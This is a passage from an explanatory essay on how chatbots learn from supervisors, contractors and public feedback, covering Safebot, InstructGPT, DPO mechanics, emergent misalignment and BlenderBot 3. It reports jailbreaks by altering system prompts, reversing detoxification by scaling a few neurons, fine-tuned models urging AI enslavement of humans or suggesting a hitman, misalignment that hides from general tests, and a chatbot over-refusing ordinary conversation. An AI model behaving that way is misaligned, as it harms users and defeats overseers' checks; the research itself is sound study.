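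The record does support the narrower conclusion that if a chatbot's shared replies change only when a person changes them, trolls have to get past that person. This follows from the design alone. Kunze's account adds that the people at Pandorabots apparently made no serious mistake while under attack.

### What approval costs

As a rough estimate, if users wrote half of ICONIQ's billion messages, spread evenly over ten years, they sent about 137,000 a day. Reading them all at five seconds each would take 190 hours a day, or 24 people working eight-hour shifts.

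However, the supervisor only has to read proposed lessons. If one message in 100 contains a lesson, there are 1,370 a day. Each might take 20 seconds to review, since the supervisor has to think about who else will receive the reply. That adds up to 7.6 hours a day, including weekends, which is a full day's work for one person and something most companies could afford.

The estimate depends heavily on how much users teach. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021) dismisses inspecting every new reply as "tedious and not tractable". In the first phase of its experiment, 93 people taught a chatbot 564 replies, about six each. Most chatbots would probably be taught fewer, because this one started empty and asked for a lesson whenever it had no answer. But if Mitsuku's 25 million users had each taught it six replies, the supervisor would have had 150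 million to read. At 20 seconds each, that would take more than 400 years of full-time work.

The supervisor's mistakes also add up. If 30% of the 1,370 daily lessons were abusive and the supervisor missed one in twenty of those, about 20 would get through each day, or 7,500 a year, and each would stay in the shared store until somebody found it. Pandorabots could avoid this by accepting very few lessons, but the chatbot would then learn very little from its users.

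### Users as reviewers

Merav Chkroun and Amos Azaria, computer scientists at Ariel University in Israel, had already proposed a cheaper arrangement in which users do the reviewing. Their 2018 paper, *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, describes Safebot, a chatbot that starts with no replies and learns them from instructions such as "If I say Where do you live? say I live inside this laptop". Each lesson takes effect for everyone without a person approving it first. If a later user objects to a reply, for instance by writing "Watch your language", Safebot moves it from the shared store to a store of malicious replies. It then rejects new lessons that are too similar to anything in that store.

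The experiment in this two-page paper had only four participants, who used Safebot one after another:

1. The first taught it 15 harmless replies.
2. The second played a malicious user and taught it 52 more, most of them offensive. Asked where it lived, Safebot could now answer "I live in hell".
3. The third chatted without special instructions, though she knew that she might see inappropriate comments. She objected to several replies, and Safebot removed them.
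4. The fourth taught it many new replies, including two offensive ones, as the researchers had asked. Safebot rejected one of the two.

This early work showed that the mechanism could function, but not how often. It succeeded in one of two attempts, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The method also exposes at least one user to an offensive reply before Safebot can remove it, whereas Mitsuku's supervisor reads the lesson before the chatbot keeps it.

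Chkroun and Azaria acknowledged another weakness. By objecting to every harmless reply, a troll could make Safebot forget what it had learned and start rejecting good lessons. Their remedy at the time was to treat a person as malicious only after users had flagged three of that person's replies. This protects honest teachers from a single false complaint, but a troll can still make Safebot forget harmless replies.

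Their 2021 experiment came close to the comparison that Microsoft and Scatter Lab never made. After 93 people had taught an unprotected version of the chatbot, the researchers copied its replies into Safebot. They randomly assigned 52 new participants to Safebot and 47 to the unprotected version. Safebot now also kept a score for each reply, which rose when users accepted the reply and fell by ten when someone objected. Safebot investigated a reply only when its score reached zero, so a single troll could not easily remove a popular reply.

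Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the chatbot had used offensive or hateful language. The average was 2.11 for Safebot and 1.74 for the unprotected version, so Safebot did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chkroun and Azaria suggest that Safebot's users spent more time discussing the offensive replies they saw. They also report that Safebot became less offensive during the experiment, while the unprotected version became more offensive.

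The experiment had little chance of finding a benefit, because few participants misbehaved. The instructions invited them to play a malicious user, but only 16 of the 192 did, and Safebot's users correctly marked nine replies as offensive. One participant apologised and refused to "teach a computer offensive or derogatory speech", adding that computers would easily pick it up from the internet.

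## Fine-tuning on human judgements and the toxicity learned in pre-training

The Safebot participant who said that computers would pick up offensive speech from the internet was in effect describing pre-training. Developers train large language models on web pages, some of which contain abuse, so a model can write insults before any troll has talked to it. Fine-tuning happens after pre-training, so it can't prevent this, but it can change how the model behaves. The best evidence for supervised training comes from models that became less toxic after developers fine-tuned them on chosen examples and human rankings.

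### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The historical case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company carried out the three stages of RLHF with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. In the weighted loss, the contractor's answer is y and every weight is 1.
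2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, which became training data for the reward model.
3. OpenAI used the reward model to train the language model on about 31,000 prompts, without further labels from people. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its stage 1 version.

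Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors wrote the answers and judged the replies. A customer who typed abuse could therefore influence the prompts InstructGPT was trained on, but not which replies counted as good. OpenAI also used no more than 200 prompts from any one customer.

OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly for their ability to recognise harmful text, but two contractors agreed on a ranking only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one judge. The company also decided to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, even if the user asked for something harmful. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested, among other things, bribing an employee. GPT-3 had responded to the same question with a list of similar questions, which was useless but harmless.

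### InstructGPT's toxicity under three instructions

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text that tends to draw toxic continuations. They included about as many very toxic openings as mild ones, so the scores are higher than in ordinary use. The models received each opening with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with one to use "maximally biased and offensive language". Perspective API, the scoring service that Dinan and colleagues also used on Kuki, rated the continuations. The table gives the average toxicity for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

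| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After stage 1 only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was clearly less toxic than GPT-3 only when the models were instructed to be respectful. In that case, its average toxicity score was 16% lower, and Ouyang and colleagues put the reduction in toxic outputs at about 25%. Without an instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT scored 40% higher than GPT-3, and a smaller version with 6 billion parameters scored 0.512, almost twice the score of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

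Contractors who rated continuations of 1,729 openings similarly found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the models were instructed to be respectful, and about as toxic when they were given no instruction.

These results make sense because the contractors preferred replies that did what the user asked. InstructGPT therefore became better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive, and learned to be polite mainly when a user requested it.

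The stage 1 model, which learned only from the contractors' written answers, had lower toxicity scores than GPT-3 under all three instructions, and the contractors rated it the least toxic of the models. But they also liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or broken. Shorter text has less room for rude language, so the model may have seemed less toxic partly because its output was less useful.

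The InstructGPT experiment compared the same pre-trained model's completions of the same openings with and without fine-tuning. Microsoft never made this comparison for Tay, so InstructGPT is much better evidence that labelled examples can reduce toxicity. But the toxicity came from pre-training rather than from conversations with users. The contractors who labelled the examples were not trolls, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when hostile people supply the labels.

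### Measurements on later models

Later tests also found that fine-tuned models are less toxic, but that hostile prompts can still produce abuse. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and reports a rate of around 1% for non-toxic openings. The researchers could still obtain toxic text by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. For example, they told the model that it did not need to align with human morals.

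A survey of safety tests, *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), describes a multilingual evaluation in which models were less toxic after instruction and preference training than before. The choice of preference-training method made little difference.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models mostly gave non-toxic replies to non-toxic prompts, but that every model in the study was highly likely to give toxic replies to toxic ones. Models explicitly fine-tuned against toxicity did better than the others.

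*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxicity in four instruction-tuned models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. Between 33.7% and 39.5% of their replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about prejudice, were toxic. This was a stress test, and ordinary users would see a much lower rate. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to the largest commercial chatbots. The paper doesn't give scores for the same models before fine-tuning, so the figures show how much toxicity remained but not how much fine-tuning had removed.

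These numbers and InstructGPT's don't establish a trend, because the studies used different prompts and different definitions of a toxic reply. Even two studies that both use Perspective API may not be comparable, because the service can change between versions, as *TriEval* (2026) points out.

### What preference training changes inside a model

A fine-tuned model might write less abuse because training removed its ability to write it, or because the model kept the ability but seldom uses it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in GPT2-medium, a small language model with 24 layers.

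At each layer, the model updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Part of each update comes from 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a "key", which determines how strongly it responds to the current list, and a "value", which it adds to the list in proportion to that response. Adding a value makes some words more likely to come next.

Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, which gave them a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed the same way, and found some that mostly promote swear words and others that promote insults such as "losers" and "idiots". Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer made the model's output less toxic, which confirmed that the vectors contribute to toxicity.

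Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability that the model now gives the preferred text, divided by the probability it gave that text before training. N is the same ratio for the rejected text. β is a setting that controls how much these ratios count, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected text, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1. Unlike the simpler loss with a weight of −1, this loss can never fall below 0, so there is less and less to gain from making an already rare text even rarer.

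No person ranked the pairs in this experiment. Lee and colleagues had GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia and used these continuations as the preferred texts. For the rejected texts, they used their classifier to steer the same model towards abuse. About 6,000 pairs were enough for the training.

On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208. It barely changed the model's parameters, and the toxic neurons kept almost exactly the same keys and values. But many tiny adjustments in earlier layers shifted the model's internal activations so that they matched those keys less closely, and the toxic neurons responded less strongly as a result. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic neurons.

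They then reversed the effect by multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This is strong evidence that DPO had left this model's ability to write toxic text intact.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because DPO, like the third stage of InstructGPT's training, discourages a model from moving far from its earlier version. This helps the model keep its other abilities, but probably also preserves the toxic ones.

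### Later work on the mechanism

The description of how DPO bypasses toxicity was incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested several models by setting the activity of their toxic neurons before DPO to the levels measured after it. This change alone produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction must involve other parts of the network.

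This result corrects Lee and colleagues' account of how fine-tuning reduces toxicity, but it does not contradict their finding that the toxicity could be brought back. It also fits *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), which describes toxicity as spread over many layers. In that study, an approach similar to one used to make models forget facts worked poorly on toxicity, so the researchers used a method that acts on several layers at once.

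Other preference-training methods may change a model's internals differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares three methods and finds that DPO and ORPO can make a model's internal representation of good and bad replies harder to read, while KTO preserves it better or even makes it clearer. Two models could therefore be equally polite in a test but differ in how easily an auditor could find any toxicity that remains in them.

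Fine-tuning may be able to remove more than DPO does. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes most current methods as "output suppressors" and proposes training that erases the internal differences between toxic and harmless text. On GPT2-small, the best version of this training reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.512 to 0.191, while the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The paper reports that this reduction withstood retraining and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) better than reductions from methods that act only on the output. If this holds for larger models, the bypass is a weakness of common training methods, and labelled examples could also be used to remove toxicity more durably.

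In a chatbot that uses the common methods, a hidden ability can come out in two ways. A user may find an unusual prompt that triggers it, or the developer may bring it out by retraining the model. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as 100 examples. Those researchers were trying to make the model unsafe, but a developer can also do considerable damage with data that contains no abuse.

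### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as the researchers had expected.

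The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming surprised the researchers. It sometimes praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. One model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. They first published the finding in February 2025, and an extended version appeared in Nature in January 2026.

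To measure the effect, they asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had an unmodified GPT-4o judge how harmful the answers were. They excluded incoherent answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and the fine-tuned version gave them about 20% of the time. The rate rose to about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini both had lower rates than GPT-4o.

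These percentages measure misaligned answers, not just toxic ones. The judge counted hateful answers, such as praise for Nazis, as misaligned, but also dangerous advice, such as the suggestion of a hitman. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

Still, this was supervised learning in the strict sense. The researchers had prepared the dataset in advance, and no trolls contributed to it. Screening the 6,000 answers for abusive language would not have removed any of them.

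### What the control experiments rule out

Fine-tuning might have damaged the model regardless of what the code contained, or simply weakened its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues tested such explanations with three other kinds of training data:

- **Secure code.** Models that trained on 6,000 similar tasks with safe answers did not become broadly misaligned. The effect therefore does not come from fine-tuning itself or from training on code.
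- **Insecure code on request.** The assistant gave the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for them, for example for teaching purposes. The broad effect did not appear, so insecure code alone is not sufficient to cause it.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** Other models learned to stop refusing such requests. They complied, but did not show the same misalignment on unrelated questions. The insecure-code models, by contrast, typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a loss of refusals cannot explain their behaviour.

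The second control matters most for the debate about supervision, because it changes the prompts (x) and keeps the answers (y) the same. The harmful and harmless datasets differ in whether the user wanted a flaw, so a reviewer who read only the answers could not tell them apart.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent. A programmer who puts a security hole into a program without telling the customer seems malicious, while one who supplies the same code for a class on security does not. Training on thousands of examples of the first kind may lead a model to write like a malicious person on other subjects too. The controls support this explanation but don't prove it.

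A reviewer might see little wrong with a second dataset. The researchers instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and then removed the instruction, leaving 14,927 number sequences. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on these sequences, especially when the test questions were formatted like the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model given no such instruction, or instructed to be helpful, had little or no such effect.

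*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the effect of fine-tuning as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would fit the idea that safety training leaves toxic abilities available. This may be part of the explanation, but Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had received only pre-training. That version had no safety training to lose, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the version fine-tuned for chat.

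The test on the pre-trained model has a weakness, however. The model answered everything in code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and a misaligned answer can be hard to tell apart.

Studies of models' internals suggest how such narrow training could have broad effects. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found a single direction in a Qwen model's internal numbers that corresponds to misalignment. Adding it to the ordinary chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, and removing it from the fine-tuned model eliminated the misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite researchers who found a "toxic persona" feature that grew stronger during training on insecure code. If one internal feature influences many kinds of harmful answer, training on code that strengthens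 this feature can also affect conversations about marriage.

InstructGPT's first stage and the insecure-code experiment both used supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and answers. The contractors' answers made GPT-3 somewhat less toxic, while the insecure answers made GPT-4o more harmful. Whether this training makes a model more or less harmful depends on the content of the answers in the context of their prompts.

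### Replications and attempts at prevention

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that training on these datasets led to misalignment rates of up to 40%, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In most model families, larger models were more affected. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) repeated the experiment with risky financial advice on Llama-3.3-70B, whose misalignment rate rose from 0% to 40.7%.

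Most of these datasets are at least partly artificial. A model that one group trained on incorrect answers written by people also became broadly misaligned, but many of its answers were incoherent. It is therefore less clear how often mistakes in ordinary human-written data would have this effect.

Careful selection helps if the developer knows what to look for, as the secure-code control shows. But the number sequences contained no harmful sentences, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists other causes that a search for harmful text would miss. These include "reward hacking", in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its developer scores it, and even reinforcement learning with rewards that involve no harmful content.

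Adding safe examples looked more promising. Betley and colleagues report that one study found emergent misalignment only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the training examples. In a set of 6,000, that is 4,500 bad examples, so trolls who supplied 30% of the data would fall well short. The same study found that a small amount of later training on good examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples were about a different subject.

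Stopping the training early would probably not help. Betley and colleagues found that a Qwen model's misalignment began to diverge from that of the secure-code version after about 40 training steps, while the model was still learning the coding task. They could not find a convenient point at which it had learned the task without becoming misaligned. Another option is to change a model's activations while it writes, but on Llama-3.3-70B this reduced the misalignment rate only from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

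Misalignment can seem cured when it is not. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues (2026) diluted the bad data with good examples, added harmless training afterwards, or used "inoculation prompting", which means asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. With all three methods, the misalignment disappeared from general tests but remained on prompts that resembled the original training data.

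This makes the 75% threshold less reassuring, since a model below it might pass the standard questions and still misbehave in some contexts. It also casts doubt on the control in which users asked for insecure code, which works much like inoculation prompting. A developer who has diluted or repaired a doubtful dataset would need to test the model on prompts similar to those in the data, as well as on general questions.

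## BlenderBot 3: training on votes from the public

OpenAI chose the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's examples and told them what to look for, but a chatbot that learns from the public gets its labels from anyone who uses it. Meta tried this with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In 2023, Meta's researchers released the conversations and votes, described a retrained version called BlenderBot 3x, and reported which training methods had worked. The models are now old, but this is probably still the fullest published record of training a public chatbot on its users' feedback.

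### The public demonstration

Meta built BlenderBot 3 by fine-tuning OPT-175B, its own 175-billion-parameter language model, on data from paid workers. The chatbot could search the internet and keep a long-term memory of its conversations. A safety classifier checked its replies and replaced any it flagged as unsafe with a canned response.

Three days after the launch, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that BlenderBot 3 had shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. A day later, Meyer (2022) described in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* how Meta defended the experiment.

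The offensive replies of the first days can't have come from training on the demonstration's users, although they looked like a repeat of Tay, especially as Meta had advertised a chatbot that would improve through conversation. Meta collected conversations first and retrained in large batches months later, so the model did not change while people were talking to it. The replies could have come from the original training data, from a web page the chatbot had just found, or from what the user had written earlier in the same conversation.

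In a note added later to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, called the chatbot's offensive replies painful to see but said that users had flagged only 0.11% of its responses as inappropriate. That figure is a poor measure of how often BlenderBot 3 was offensive, because users voted on only about 4% of its messages. Xu and colleagues later had paid raters judge a sample, and the raters found 1.1% of the messages inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged.

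### Who took part and how they voted

The demonstration produced more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 items of feedback. Meta had asked users to agree not to deliberately provoke offensive statements, but many did anyway. Xu and colleagues used the 227,637 conversations from before 18 November 2022 for their experiments. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. These adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total and contained 29% of the users' messages, which they round to 30% of participants. They call the threshold relatively arbitrary, and lowering it to 1% would raise the share of adversarial conversations to 47%.

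The amount of hostility also depended on publicity. Before the launch, adversarial conversations were much rarer among the small number of people Meta had recruited through advertisements. After the press and social media took notice, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. A trial without publicity can therefore mislead a developer about how the public will behave, which may partly explain why Microsoft's user studies did not prepare it for Tay's reception.

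To find out how far users' votes could be trusted, Xu and colleagues had three paid raters judge each message in a sample, with the majority deciding:

| User's verdict on the chatbot's message | Messages | Share that raters judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No vote | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
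| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

A thumbs-up adds little information, because most of the messages without a vote were good too. A thumbs-down is more informative, but raters approved of 49% of the messages that users had rejected, when each reason for rejection is weighted by its number of messages. Overall, users and raters agreed about 70% of the time. Much of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, since OpenAI's selected contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of their rankings.

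Trolls do not seem to have reversed their votes on a large scale. If they had, the replies they liked would have been worse than the ones they ignored. In adversarial conversations, the raters approved of 80.9% of the liked replies and 76.6% of those without a vote. The gap was somewhat wider in the other conversations, where they approved of 91.7% and 84.8%. Votes from adversarial users were therefore less informative, but on average they still favoured the better replies.

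### From votes to a reward model

Xu and colleagues used these verdicts to train a reward model, here a classifier that labels messages as good or bad. They tested several versions on messages that all three raters had agreed about. Users cast 94,428 votes in all, and a reward model trained on them was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out users whose votes looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. A model trained instead on the 22,928 verdicts from paid raters was right 88.8% of the time.

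In a separate comparison, a reward model trained on 1,931 labels from paid raters was slightly more accurate than one trained on about 80,000 votes. The test favoured the raters' labels, however, because raters had also supplied the answers it treated as correct. A user who disliked a reply for a reason the raters couldn't see would count as wrong.

The votes were a worse guide to safety. The reward model trained on them distinguished safe from unsafe messages 79.4% of the time on a standard test, compared with 98.2% for a version also trained on paid ratings and existing safety datasets. Xu and colleagues used the second version as their standard reward model.

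### The Cringe loss

For bad replies, Meta used the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022). It uses the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token. A higher score means a higher probability.

For each token in a bad reply, the method compares that token's score with the score of the alternative it draws from the model's other likely choices:

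L = log(1 + e^(b − a))

Here b is the score of the token in the bad reply and a is the score of the alternative. Suppose the bad reply is "You are an idiot". After "You are an", the model gives "idiot" a score of 5 and "expert" a score of 4. If the method draws "expert" as the alternative, the loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. Training lowers the score of "idiot" and raises that of "expert". Once the scores reach 2 and 5, the loss is only 0.05 and further training can barely reduce it, unlike with a weight of −1.

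Developers add this term to the ordinary loss on good replies, multiplied by a setting that controls how much the bad examples count. The method has two weaknesses:

- It penalises every token of the bad reply, including the harmless "You", "are" and "an".
- The alternatives come from the model itself. If the model's second choice after "You are an" is another insult, training may make that insult more likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives.

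A second round of training can correct some of these mistakes. The retrained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and the labelled replies go into the training data. If the model has replaced one insult with another, the new insult also becomes a bad example.

In the original experiment, Adolphs and colleagues trained a small chatbot with 400 million parameters and gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia to answer. The share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round of training and to 99.9% after two. The classifier that measured this had also labelled replies for the second round, which could have inflated the score. However, Perspective API, which was not used in the training, also showed a strong improvement.

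The votes on BlenderBot 3 were not specifically about safety, and some of them were false, whereas the labels in that experiment specifically marked texts as safe or unsafe and were assumed to contain no false ones.

### Imitation compared with feedback

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training on the public's conversations, using a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters, which took less compute to retrain. In each case they added data from the demonstration to the chatbot's existing training data and some public dialogue datasets. The public datasets made little difference on their own.

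The standard reward model scored the resulting replies. A second measure, F1, showed how closely the words in each reply matched those in a reference answer from members of the research lab. Higher scores are better on both.

| What the chatbot learned from | Replies the reward model judged good | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data only | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Users' messages, as text to imitate | 79.0% | 15.27 |
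| The chatbot's own messages, as text to imitate | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| The chatbot's own messages, with users' votes | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| The same, with labels from a reward model trained on votes | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| The same, with labels from the standard reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |

BlenderBot 3 got worse when it learned by copying what the public wrote, and better when it learned from the same public's opinions of its replies. The commentators on Tay would have expected both results.

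This is partly because the users wrote worse messages than the chatbot did. Paid raters judged 66.3% of the users' messages good, compared with 83.1% of the chatbot's. Xu and colleagues also point out that they tested models on the chatbot's side of the conversation, which put a model that had learned to write like a user at a disadvantage.

Still, imitation lowered the score by only 4.3 points, a far milder decline than Tay's collapse. The users' messages were only part of the training data, and most were not abusive. The score also measures general quality, so an off-topic reply can lower it. Xu and colleagues give separate safety results for the original model and several feedback-trained ones, but none for the model that imitated users. The comparison therefore supports feedback as a way to get better replies, but it does not show which method produces less toxicity.

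The raw votes were hardly more useful than no votes. Training on them raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points over simple imitation of the chatbot's own messages, and lowered F1. A reward model trained on the same kind of votes did much better, probably because it could label the millions of messages on which nobody had voted and was less affected by individual mistakes. If one troll approves of an insult but most people who receive similar insults reject them, the reward model will probably label the insult as bad. It would mislabel the insult if trolls cast most of the votes on that kind of reply.

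Paid ratings and safety data added another 0.9 points, but this gain may be overstated, because the standard reward model both labelled the training data for the last row and scored the result. A chatbot trained on that model's labels will tend to get high scores from it even where people would see no improvement. The problem is smaller for the other rows, because that reward model did not label their training examples. F1 does not depend on the reward model and also rose, which suggests that at least some of the gain was real.

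After a second round of training with the standard reward model, the score was 94.5% according to the paper's table but 90.4% according to its text, the same as after one round. The text may repeat the earlier number, but it is unclear from the paper which figure is correct.

### Better replies that were no safer

For the safety test, Xu and colleagues sorted conversations from the demonstration into four levels of hostility. At level 0, the original safety classifier had flagged nothing in the conversation. At level 3, it had flagged at least 5% of the messages, and the reward model had rated the chatbot's original reply as bad. The level 3 percentages therefore come from a stress test deliberately built from past failures.

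An updated safety classifier then classified the new replies. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter models without the additional classifier that would normally block unsafe replies. From the third row on, the models used the general feedback plus something else.

| Training | Replies judged good | Safe at level 0 | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
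| Original model | 83.3% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| General good/bad feedback | 90.4% | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| + unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 90.4% | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| + one canned reply as a good example | 39.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| + varied canned replies as good examples | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| + varied canned replies, as bad examples in safe conversations | 90.4% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
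| + the previous row's examples and unsafe replies as bad examples | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

General feedback improved the replies as scored by the reward model, but in the most hostile conversations the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. That fall may be due to chance. All the safety figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 replies per level of hostility, and at that sample size two equally safe models could easily differ by up to 6 percentage points. The margin would be smaller if both models answered the same messages. But there is no sign of improvement at any level, even though the reward model that supplied the labels had been trained on safety data.

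Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that "good" and "bad" cover many things besides safety. Paid raters classed only about one in 15 of the chatbot's bad messages as inappropriate, so most of the bad examples taught it to avoid nonsense or to stay on topic. The second is that some unsafe replies may have been labelled "good", in which case training made them more likely.

The gap between laboratory tests and real conversations may also have contributed. The reward model's 98.2% accuracy on safety was measured on a dataset written by paid workers. The original safety classifier scored 93.64 out of 100 on that dataset, but only 51.42 on conversations from the demonstration. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the unsafe replies that users saw were the ones the classifier had missed. After training on labelled examples from the demonstration, the updated classifier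 scored 98.44 on the demonstration conversations, though it did worse than before on one older set of adversarial examples.

### What to say instead

Labelling unsafe replies as bad examples didn't solve the problem either. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies only returned to about its original level, and overall quality dropped sharply. Xu and colleagues found that the chatbot too often wrote incoherent messages. Training with the Cringe loss had taught it what to avoid in a difficult conversation, but it had too few examples of what to write instead.

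So the researchers took conversations in which the chatbot had given an unsafe reply and replaced that reply with a canned one, such as "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" In the weighted loss, x is still the hostile conversation, but y is now the harmless canned reply. The share of safe replies at level 3 rose to 99.4%.

In the first version of this method, the same sentence for changing the subject appeared so often in the training data that the chatbot used it even when nobody had said anything sensitive. The reward model classified only 39.7% of the chatbot's replies as good. A safety test alone would have missed this problem, because a chatbot that always changes the subject would pass.

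Xu and colleagues restored the score in two steps. They first varied the canned replies by inserting a name or topic from the user's last message, to link the refusal to its context. For instance, if a user asked for a joke about nurses, the chatbot might be trained to reply that talking about nurses in this context seemed to be a sensitive subject. This raised the score to 87.7%, but the chatbot still refused too often. They then added harmless conversations in which a canned reply counted as a bad example. With examples of when to refuse and when not to, the chatbot scored 90.4%, as high as with general feedback alone.

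The same sentence was therefore labelled a good example after a hostile message and a bad one after a friendly message. Labels also depended on context in the insecure-code experiments.

One weakness of the figures above 99% is that the updated safety classifier that graded the replies had also picked out the unsafe examples for training. A canned refusal is also about the easiest reply for this classifier to rate as safe. The chatbot may have learned to refuse in the kinds of conversation that the classifier recognises, so less familiar hostility could still have drawn an unsafe reply. Even so, an increase of almost 40 points is far too large to be due to chance.

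The public's votes had little to do with that increase. Hostile users supplied the difficult conversations, which showed where the chatbot failed. The classifier, trained on data from paid raters and existing safety datasets, determined what counted as unsafe, and researchers wrote the replacement replies. Trolls can be very useful to a developer under this arrangement, because they supply the prompts but have no say in which replies the chatbot is trained to give.

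### The full-size model

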